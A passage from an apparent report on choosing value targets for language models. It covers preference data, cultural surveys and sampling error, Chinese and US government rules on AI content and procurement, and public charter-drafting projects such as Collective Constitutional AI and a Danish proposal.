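The participants' comments suggest that the second kind of reason is much more common. Yao and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons people gave in 775 of the PRISM conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. The share that mentioned values was 5.7% for the quarter of reply pairs with the most similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the middle two quarters, and 10.4% for the most different quarter, so it didn't rise steadily as the replies' values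 grew further apart.

People don't always notice or report why they like an answer, so values probably influenced more choices than this. Still, a developer who treats such ratings as a record of local values will mostly be measuring what people find useful. The two are easily confused. For example, Liang and colleagues include fluency, creativity and factuality among the seven "value dimensions" they drew from the PRISM participants' stated preferences.

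Stated preferences didn't predict people's reactions well either. Before the conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important various qualities were in a model, and the answers were only weakly related to what participants later praised in the replies. Participants also disagreed about how important it was for a model to reflect their values. Their ratings averaged 54 on a scale from 0 to 100 and varied widely, while factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged above 85.

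Choices are also limited by the answers on offer, and adding participants can't fix this. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, the data won't show that anyone wanted a religious reply.

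Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. One reply was a model's default, one was balanced, and the other two leaned in opposite directions, for example towards religion and tradition or towards reason and social change. People's choices varied widely in every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their replies leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed.

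Drawing several replies from the same model didn't help much, since a set of four contained a traditional reply only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" in one go, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. A model still writes the traditional reply, so a believer may be choosing between a secular answer and a model's approximation of a religious one. That is better than having no religious answer, but a regional project could also have local people write some of the candidate replies.

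### What judgments on particular cases can show

A team could also ask people directly what the shop owner should do and why. Re3Culture works this way. Yao and colleagues gathered questions from chatbot logs and earlier datasets, then used a language model to discard the ones that facts alone could settle. They had it search the web for signs that people in the country face each situation. They also had several models answer while playing members of different cultures, and dropped questions on which the answers didn't differ in substance.

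Participants then chose from the remaining questions. They could work only on a question that they rated at least 4 out of 5 on each of three criteria: its importance in their culture, how differently other cultures would answer it, and how likely it was to come up in real life. One question was whether neighbours should press residents to keep their air conditioning at 25°C during a heatwave. Participants ranked the values that mattered to the case, wrote an answer and listed responses they would consider inappropriate. This produced 6,402 records on 4,219 questions.

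The reasons matter because people can reach the same verdict from different values. A participant from Singapore and one from China both thought that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean put accurate, verified information first, while the Chinese participant put public safety and order first. They might well disagree about a true report that was likely to cause a panic, and a model trained only on their verdicts could not predict that.

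The order of the ranked values adds a modest amount of information, because most written answers fitted either order. A model judge rated 95.3% of the answers as fitting the values their writers had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answers unchanged, 84.5% still fitted.

The researchers' choice of cases limits what the data can show about whole cultures. They looked for questions that divide cultures, so the collection will tend to make the four countries seem more different than they are in everyday life. If the models playing cultural roles missed a real difference, participants may never have seen the question that would have revealed it. Models also supplied most of the wording for the lists of values, although participants could add their own. To avoid this bias in the cases, a project could take them from local advice columns, court records or the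 questions people bring to a municipal help desk.

Each participant answered every case twice, once for themselves and once as they thought their community would expect. The two answers can differ a great deal. In 2020 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported that most of the young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. A model built on what those men thought their neighbours believed would have passed on a norm most of them didn't hold. But a wife who wants to know how people will react to her working outside the home needs to hear about the perceived norm, because her neighbours may act on it.

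Yao and colleagues found that personal and community answers were similar but not the same. Part of the difference in the written cases may come from the study's quality control rule, which failed annotators if more than 80% of their paired answers were highly similar. This gave annotators who agreed with their community a reason to invent disagreements.

### What simulated respondents can show

Real participants are expensive. Re3Culture cost between \$15 and \$28.50 per participant-hour, depending on the country. Prompting a language model to answer as a 60-year-old Korean farmer costs almost nothing, even if repeated a thousand times.

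Yao and colleagues compared their participants with simulations by leading general models, models built in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and versions of one model that they had fine-tuned on cultural data. The models answered as themselves, as a typical member of the culture, or as a person with a particular age, gender and background.

On Schwartz's questionnaire, giving the models a role brought their answers closer to those of the human sample, but random subsets of the real participants, some with only a fifth of them, were closer still. Roles didn't consistently help on the concrete cases. The simulated people varied less than the real groups did. They resembled adults under 45 more than older ones, and in Singapore they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, their answers were closer to what participants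 thought their community believed than to what participants believed themselves.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models. The random subsets came from the same sample that served as the standard, so they were bound to resemble it. Each simulated person also answered only once, at a setting that keeps a model's output fairly predictable, which may account for some of the missing variety.

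The direction of the errors is the bigger problem. Projects usually use simulation to fill in answers for people they failed to reach, who are likely to be old, poor or members of small minorities. Simulated answers seem least reliable for at least two of these groups. They also lean towards a culture's public image, which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that post-training favours the behaviour people endorse. A model trained on these answers would largely learn the picture of the country already built into existing models. Simulation is safer for testing a questionnaire, because a model's answers may reveal a confusing question and can be kept out of the target.

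### How many people are enough

Suppose a project decides to ask real people, and 52% of them say that the shop owner should hire her nephew. Whether it can call this the majority view depends on how many answered. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, of whom a share $p$ gives a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If researchers repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within this margin of the true figure. When opinion is split near the middle, the margin is about 8 percentage points with 143 valid respondents and about 7 with 205. So 52% of 143 people is compatible with any true figure from about 44% to 60%, and the result doesn't establish which side has the majority. That 52% is 74 people, and if three of them had answered the other way, the other side would have had the majority in the sample.

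A result has to reach about 58% with 143 respondents, or 57% with 205, before its whole range lies above one half. To call 52% a majority with the same confidence, the project would need about 2,400 people. Zhang and colleagues had around 3,000 per country on average, which is enough. Re3Culture had 186 participants each in Japan and South Korea, so even if these were random samples, the margin of error on a question that everyone answered would be about 7 points. Its concrete cases have far fewer answers per question, with 6,402 records on 4,219 questions, or about 1.5 people per question on average. The data can therefore show how people reason across a whole topic but not how a country divides on a particular case.

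The margin of error grows quickly when a project examines groups within the population. If the 143 respondents include 72 men and 71 women, the margin on the difference between them is about 16 points. That is a serious limitation for a question like the permission rule, where the most important finding may be whether wives and husbands disagree. A minority that makes up a tenth of the sample would have 14 respondents and a margin of roughly 26 points. To measure a small group's views more precisely, a project has to recruit more of its members than their share of the population would suggest, then give each of them less weight when calculating the national figure.

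Claims about variation need the same caution. Yao and colleagues report an average difference on Schwartz's questionnaire of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. This suggests that age, gender and region matter nearly as much as nationality. But some of the demographic groups must have been small, and small groups differ partly by chance, so 0.306 is probably too high. The much larger European survey still supports the broader point that no single profile describes a country.

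All these margins are valid only if everyone in the population had an equal chance of taking part. People choose whether to join online panels, which introduces errors that the formula leaves out. Kirk and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people do studies for pay, and acknowledge that their participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Yao and colleagues found only dozens of available people on Prolific in China and Singapore, so they hired local recruitment firms instead. They accepted only people at least somewhat familiar with language models, and they don't claim that their samples match the national populations.

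Suppose that a quarter of adults in the shop owner's country have degrees, and that 60% of graduates favour the nephew but only 40% of non-graduates do. The national figure is then 45%. If graduates make up 60% of an online sample, the expected survey result is 52%. Tripling the number of respondents without changing the share of graduates would shrink the margin of error, but the expected result would still be 52%.

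The project can correct for this by giving each graduate's answers less weight and everyone else's more. With 143 respondents, this would move the expected result back to 45%, but the answers would carry only as much information as those of about 95 people, and the margin of error would rise from 8 points to 10. The correction also assumes that non-graduates who answer online surveys think like those who don't. If people who never go online are more attached to hiring family, weighting can't reveal it, and interviewers will have to visit them at home.

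## Targets laid down by governments

A government can set a model's values without surveying anyone. It already has official values in its constitution, laws and leaders' speeches, and its officials can block a model or refuse to buy it. But they still have to turn those values into something a company can check. China and the United States have done this in very different ways.

### China's values as a test

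Since 2012, the Chinese Communist Party has promoted twelve "core socialist values", which include harmony, patriotism and friendliness. In 2023, seven central government bodies applied these values to AI in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures cover companies that offer generated content to the public in mainland China, but not laboratories that only use their models internally. Under Article 4, providers must uphold the values and must not generate content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, material that harms the nation's image, ethnic hatred, obscenity and fake information.

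The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025, tests for violations because it would be hard to measure how much harmony a model upholds. It lists 31 risks. The first eight come under the heading of content that violates the core socialist values and closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Nine more are kinds of discrimination, and the rest mostly concern business conduct and personal rights. A model can therefore pass without showing any patriotism or friendliness, as long as it avoids the forbidden content.

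The checks begin with the training data. Providers sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and they must reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy". Human reviewers must also approve every example that a provider uses to teach the model safe behaviour. The finished model then faces three tests:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
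|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers show none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from avoiding violations by making its model refuse every question about China. Its question bank has to cover the country's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. If the bank included a history teacher's question about what happened in her province during the famine of 1959 to 1961, a refusal would count against the model. But an answer that harmed the national image would be a violation under the first test. The safest reply is probably one that keeps to the official account.

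The pass marks are averages, though, so a model can pass while refusing every question on one topic. A bank of 500 questions that the model should answer needs only 20 about China's political system. A model that refused all 20 and answered everything else would refuse 4% of the full bank, which is low enough to pass. Companies would be unwise to rely on this, because officials can inspect a service, order corrections and suspend it.

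The standard is formally a recommendation, and its test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". The editors of the English translation, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wonder how enforceable its stricter measures are given the fierce competition among Chinese companies. The standard gets much of its force from its link to filing. A company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe two filings, one for the algorithm with the central regulator and one for the generative service with the provincial regulator.

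Companies had filed 346 services by March 2025, including DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total had reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered only locally because they call a model that another provider has filed. One company's reading of the official values can therefore spread to many products. The target also shapes models after release, because a provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the case.

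In July 2026, China added rules for chatbots that act as companions. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists violations of the core socialist values among the prohibited content, along with "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. An earlier draft would also have required providers to train on datasets that conform to the core socialist values, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. This demands more than removing forbidden material, because a text can be lawful and harmless without conforming to any official value.

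### America's values as a condition of sale

The US government has much less power to tell private companies what values to put in a model. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech would probably defeat a law that forced political content into a company's charter. They expect politicians to try anyway, because a charter is written in plain English and a change to it affects everything the model later learns. But they think the government has more freedom as a customer, since it can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its specifications.

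In July 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking requires models to be accurate and objective, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality rules out manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

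These principles can conflict. Suppose a ranger at a former plantation, now a national park, asks a federal model why Black families nearby own less land than white families. Truth-seeking requires the model to report the relevant research, some of which attributes such gaps to systemic racism. But the order defines DEI to include incorporating the concept of systemic racism into a model. The model can explain what the term means if the ranger asks, because she raised it. It is less clear whether mentioning the concept would count as accuracy or dogma when she asks only about land.

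The official guidance, issued in December 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, did not settle such cases either. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask about standing instructions, content filters and the results of the seller's own bias tests. The guidance contains no question bank or pass mark, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

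The wording has softened since then, at least in the contract terms of the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Its March 2026 draft called DEI a dogma, and its June draft dropped the phrase, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the October version also dropped the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time.

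The Pentagon was stricter the same month. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them template contract language. A company could therefore face different terms from two parts of the same government.

EPIC, a privacy group, and its partners objected to an earlier GSA draft because it left neutrality undefined and let officials choose the tests. They warned that an administration could use that discretion to push developers towards its own politics. The softer wording addresses only part of this objection, since officials still choose the tests and developers, unlike providers in China, don't know the pass mark.

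### State-backed models and local versions of global ones

A government can also pay for its own model. Qatar's communications ministry sponsored Fanar, which the Qatar Computing Research Institute built for Arabic speakers. According to its developers' 2025 technical report, Fanar sends religious questions to a separate system that retrieves Islamic texts and uses them to answer. The choice of texts therefore sets much of the target for those questions, and whoever makes it has a large say in which school of Islamic law a user's answers come from. This matters when a Sunni and a Shia user ask about inheritance, because their traditions can divide an estate differently. It also matters because nearly nine in ten of Qatar's residents are foreigners, many of them not Muslim.

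The owner of a model may not control its values if a foreign company built it. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Humain's Arabic model for Saudi Arabia, helped draft China's standard. That doesn't show that the Arabic model follows Chinese rules, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. But such a model is worth testing on Chinese politics as well as Arab customs.

Global companies also adapt their models for governments. In the late-2025 version of its charter, the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that localisation should never override the document's higher-level principles, but made an exception for legal compliance. This exception matters because a state can turn its values into law. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that Apple's AI service had completed filing in China for use on tablets and laptops. Changes made for one government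 may also interest another, since US agencies can ask sellers what they changed to comply with foreign rules.

### Whether official values show in the answers

In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Every model did worse in Chinese than in English, but the language made less difference than the model's country of origin.

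The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology can't fully explain it. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the training text. Censors had removed a lot of political writing from the Chinese web, and a model trained on what remained might give less informed answers on these subjects even without a government target. A better test would compare the same Chinese model before and after post-training.

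Refusals are also the easiest effect to count. A company that brings its refusal rate below 5% by teaching the model to give official answers fluently would look more open in a study of refusals, although its users might learn no more about what happened. Researchers therefore need to check what the answers leave out, as well as how often the model answers.

A comparable test of the American order would be to ask the federal and commercial versions of a company's model the same political questions. If the answers matched, the order might have had no effect, or the company might have changed both versions to avoid maintaining separate ones.

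### The case for letting a government decide

The best argument for having governments write the targets is that they have an authority to settle disagreements that companies lack. People in a democracy can vote out a government whose target they dislike, but not the staff of an AI company. A government can also enforce its target. China can block a foreign service that breaks its rules, and a US agency can cancel a contract and charge the seller for removing the model. By contrast, the public universities that drafted Switzerland's charter can't impose it on anyone else's model.

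The argument from authority is strongest for laws that a legislature has debated and passed, but Chinese ministries wrote the 2023 measures, and the American order came from the president alone. China also has no competitive national elections in which voters could reject the target. The United States does, but voters choose a president for many reasons, and the target can reverse when the presidency changes hands. Brookings points out that Trump's position on equity in AI is the opposite of his predecessor's. A model that changed its account of racism after each election would be accountable in a sense, but the ranger might reasonably distrust it, because an election doesn't change the facts.

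Consultation can help between elections. GSA took two rounds of comments on its clause and changed it, partly because of criticism from industry. But contractors have the money and lawyers to respond to a contract clause, while most people who will read the model's answers don't know that the clause exists. The same imbalance appears in China, where companies, universities and state institutes, including one run by the police ministry, drafted the standard. None of them represents users or religious minorities. The standard does prohibit ethnic and religious discrimination, which protects minorities from some abuse. But if a member of a minority asks how the state treats her people, an honest answer may count as undermining national unity.

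A state has a good claim to decide what a model must not help people do, such as commit fraud. It has a much weaker claim to decide what a model should say about the state's own record, because officials have a stake in the answer.

### Telling doctrine from opinion

Officials might reply that the public agrees with them. Ordinary surveys can't settle this where people are afraid to disagree, but a list experiment can help. Researchers give one random group a list of harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the government". The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

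$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{long list}} - \bar{y}_{\text{short list}}$$

If the averages are 2.5 and 1.9, about 60% agree, and nobody has revealed their own answer. In 2024 Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick reported using this method in China. More than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. The method doesn't always find a large gap. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried it in Russia in 2015, they concluded that most of Vladimir Putin's reported support was genuine. List experiments need large samples, and some respondents may still hide their views, but a builder could use one to check whether people privately hold a value that their government attributes to them.

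People may sincerely agree with a government's values because the government taught them those values. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) studied a new politics curriculum that reached different Chinese provinces in different years. Students who had been taught it held views closer to the ones the government wanted to teach, including greater trust in officials. Their views were sincere, and a descriptive target should record them. But their answers aren't fully independent support for the government's values, because its curriculum helped shape them.

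For a more direct check, officials could publish a sample of test questions and answers with the official grades, and researchers could ask a random sample of residents to grade the same answers anonymously. If most residents accepted answers that the officials failed, the target would be doctrine on those questions. In the United States, researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans to grade the answers that an agency flags as ideological. If only the president's supporters agreed with the flags, it would be hard to call the standard neutral.

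## Targets drafted with the public

Residents can help write the target as well as grade a government's test answers. Several projects have tried this, and they differ in whom they invite, what they ask and what document they produce. An invented case helps to compare them. A woman has terminal cancer, and her doctor has told only her son. The son asks a model whether to tell her. Some families would hide the news out of kindness, while others would see that as a betrayal.

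### Voting on principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the American public to write a charter. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because trials without this filter had produced poor data. The sample therefore left out the people who knew least about the technology, although it may affect them too.

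Participants used Polis, an online tool for voting on other people's statements. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's charter. Participants generally had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and some statements they considered irrelevant. They dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, for example, because a new charter couldn't give a chatbot the means to do it. That was a technical judgment at the time, but many models can now send emails, so removing the same statement today would be a policy decision.

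The researchers ranked the remaining statements by a score that rewards agreement across opinion groups. They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's charter. This made the two charters easier to compare, but the participants didn't choose the cut-off. Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for a model judge.

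About half the ideas in the public's charter also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's charter put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their charters. They scored about equally on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, race and disability. Human raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred Anthropic's model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to choosing it in about 53% of comparisons.

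Both models answered opinion-poll questions more like liberals than like conservatives. Although Americans wrote its charter, the public's model resembled Americans of every political group slightly less than the company's model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. That makes sense for a normative target, since the participants were describing how a chatbot should behave and hadn't asked it to share their politics.

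The charter would help the son less. Honesty and kindness could both win broad support, but participants didn't vote on which should come first when the two conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

CIP later gave the same voting method to smaller groups, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and Americans returning from long prison sentences. CIP's *Community Models* describes a system that applies each group's charter while the model is in use. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the charter and revises it. The former prisoners wanted the model to recommend getting legal advice before contact with a parole officer. They explained that therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this.

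But the groups made little use of the finished models. CIP thinks this is because people can already prompt an ordinary chatbot to suit themselves. It now thinks collective charters are most useful for systems that individuals can't control, such as a hospital's triage software or a school district's AI tutor. This suggests that a regional project should start with the chatbot that handles benefit claims. The project would also need to invite people from more than one profession, since technology journalists can't represent Sri Lanka as a whole.

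### Asking for the value behind a view

Votes on short statements tend to favour vague ones. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of "The AI should always do the right thing", which gained support in the Polis exercise but gives a model almost no guidance. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts from particular cases. They recruited 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three possible user questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

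A chatbot then interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask about a similar choice they had made or a person they admired. The method defines a value as something people pay attention to when choosing that also matters to them beyond the choice itself. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate talk, but only the second consideration reflects a value. The chatbot wrote each person's value on a card, and 97% of participants ended up with a card.

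In the son's case, one card might have the model look for signs of how much his mother wants to know, and another might have it look for ways to keep her last months peaceful.

Next, participants read short stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers identified the leading values using PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. With this method, if participants judge "find out what she wants to know" wiser than "always tell the truth", and "always tell the truth" wiser than "do what the doctor did", the first value gains from both judgments, even if nobody compared it directly with the third.

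Some evidence suggests that this method gives weight to relevant experience. The value most common among women who had had or considered an abortion, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one question, but nobody had to decide in advance whose experience counted. Participants also seemed satisfied, with 89% agreeing that their own value had ended up in a fair position.

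The stories are a weakness of the method. GPT-4 wrote them with instructions to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants heard a case for only one side. A story about a son who learns to respect his mother's right to know might persuade a majority, but so might one about a son who realises that he wanted to tell her mainly to make himself feel better. Showing each story and its reverse to different random groups would reveal how much the results depend on the writing.

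Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest eventually using real people's stories. The risk is more serious for a regional project, because the target could include a foreign model's idea of wisdom that local people appear to have approved. Klingefjord and colleagues also don't know whether the method would find as much agreement in countries such as Nigeria, China or the United Arab Emirates.

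### Finding principles in what people have already written

Interviewing people takes time, a median of 15 minutes each in that study. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that draws principles from reasons and opinions people have already written down, so it needs no new participants.

As with the PRISM ratings, choices alone can hide people's reasons. In one dataset, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply asks for the message in English, and a longer one asks what the words mean. The rater chose the longer reply because the shorter one sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail.

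The researchers had a language model turn such reasons into general principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group. They kept the five that best predicted people's choices. They took another five from PRISM, whose participants had described the principles they thought AI should follow. Ratings alone would miss problems that current models rarely cause. Fairness came up in only 0.7% of the raters' reasons, compared with 11.5% of the PRISM statements.

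Bell and colleagues tested their ten-principle charter with 101 people, against a charter that an earlier method had inferred from choices alone. Of the 51 people who compared the whole charters, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. The other 50 rated principles one at a time, without knowing which charter they came from. They showed no clear preference, though they rated the earlier method's principles as slightly fairer, at 4.33 out of 5 against 4.08.

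Perhaps people notice that a charter lacks something only when they see the whole list. If so, a project that has people vote on principles one by one, as the Polis exercise did, should also ask them to judge the result as a whole. The study doesn't show that people preferred the new charter because of the written reasons, though. The older method had no access to the PRISM statements, which may explain the preference. A third charter based only on those statements would help separate the two effects.

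Nobody whose words went into the charter had agreed to it, so Bell and colleagues describe the results as candidates that the people concerned should discuss and ratify.

### What a developer does with the answers

People can take part in drafting and still have no power over the result. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. They ranked four replies to each of several sensitive requests and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's charter, the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. They differed most often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

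The 80% figure may overstate how well the charter matched people's views. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement could come from that training rather than the charter.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants didn't see the final proposals, so they couldn't correct misreadings of their views. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as something the company is still investing in.

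*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for how much power a developer gives up. At level 0, the developer decides alone. At level 1, the public informs its decision. At level 2, the public's text takes effect unless the developer changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance. At level 3, the text is binding as long as it is feasible. The top two levels also give the public control over when such processes happen and how they work.

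Ovadya and colleagues place the Polis exercise at level 1. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its rules for merging, rewording and rejecting statements beforehand. OpenAI's survey also seems to belong at level 1.

Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, is more critical. He points out that Anthropic's January 2026 charter doesn't mention the company's earlier experiment, which showed that public drafting was possible. He also thinks the charter incorporated none of the experiment's lessons, and he argues that publishing a charter lets people see a company's intentions but doesn't make the company accountable to them. Ovadya and colleagues note, however, that before publishing that charter Anthropic had used one of the public's clauses to train a deployed model.

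Developers have reasons to keep a veto over public proposals. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation, a risk that participants judging one conversation at a time might have missed. A veto with published criteria would still cover this risk, and participants could see why the developer rejected their proposals.

### A charter that records disagreement

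In their proposal for Denmark, Beltoft and colleagues want the public to keep revising the charter after the first version. They say it should have five properties. It should be *iterative*, with a defined and visible procedure for changing it, and *modular*, so that people can revise one section without rewriting the rest. It should be *justifiable*, with a source for every provision, and *positional*, making clear who wrote it and for whom. Finally, it should be *legitimate* in the sense used by the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion.

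The draft would build on existing sources. One possible source is a 2016 survey of 300,000 Danes, who ranked the welfare society, freedom, trust, equality before the law and gender equality highest. European and Danish law would set a minimum. Professional codes are also recommended, because doctors, journalists and social workers have spent decades on the kinds of problem a public chatbot will face. Medical ethics, for instance, covers in detail what patients should know.

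After discussion, a committee would give each provision one of three labels:

- **Settled** provisions have no serious objections. The son's case might fall partly under one that forbids the model to deceive a patient about her own illness.
- **Contested** provisions have a main version and at least one minority version. The main one might encourage the son to tell his mother, and the minority one might respect a family's custom of silence.
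- **Underdetermined** provisions leave a question open until someone uses the model. If the mother lives abroad, for example, the answer may depend on which country's privacy law applies.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and comes from a recognisable group. The same committee writes the majority and minority versions, since a separate body might draft the minority one badly. Keeping both versions makes it easier to notice if one group loses every time.

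The group requirement could hide a lot of disagreement. Two sisters with the same upbringing may disagree about whether to tell their mother, and neither speaks for a group. The charter also doesn't specify what a model should do with a contested provision. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both views, use the main version by default or refer the question to a person. Whoever trains or deploys the model would choose among these options and so decide what the son hears.

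### Testing the process against sabotage

An open process might also attract people who want to ruin the charter. Beltoft and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation of 1,000 citizens and a 50-seat committee. Developers held 25 seats, and randomly chosen citizens held the other 25. In each of 100 rounds, citizens made 20 proposals. Bad citizens attacked by proposing harmful provisions (capture), by falsely claiming that provisions were contested (dilution), or by dividing these roles among themselves (mixed).

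A run passed if at least 90% of the provisions in the final charter were harmless. The largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs still passed was 55% for capture, 65% for the mixed attack and 80% for dilution. Dilution did harm mainly by overloading the committee, which could handle only 20 items a round.

These thresholds depend on an assumption that every developer is honest. The voting rates show why. Bad members vote for a harmful proposal 95% of the time, and honest members do so by mistake 15% of the time. A proposal needs 25 votes, so with $b$ bad members, a harmful one can expect to pass when

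$$0.95\,b + 0.15\,(50-b) \geq 25$$

This happens at about 22 bad members. The middle column of the table converts that number into a share of the citizen population. The last column gives the simulation's results under the mixed attack when at least 75% of citizens were bad.

| Seats held by honest developers | Bad citizens needed for a harmful proposal to expect to pass | Median share of harmless provisions |
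|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 0.00 |
| 25% | 58% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.58 |
| 75% | Impossible | 1.00 |
| 100% | Impossible | 1.00 |

A run can fail at a lower share of bad citizens than the middle column suggests, because a random draw sometimes puts too many of them on the committee. Still, most of the protection comes from the developers' seats. With 75% of the seats, developers can outvote the citizens even if every citizen is bad, but they can also outvote citizens who are right. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this protection reduces citizens' power. The simulation also can't show what happens if the developers are the problem, for instance because a ministry pressures them.

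It also assumes that each provision is either harmful or harmless, and that honest members can usually tell which. That assumption suits a proposal to help people make weapons, but not the son's question, where honest people disagree about which answer does harm. Even with no bad citizens, only 77% of harmless proposals made it into the charter, because the committee couldn't keep up. A real project would need a larger committee or several working in parallel.

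### Who authorises the first procedure

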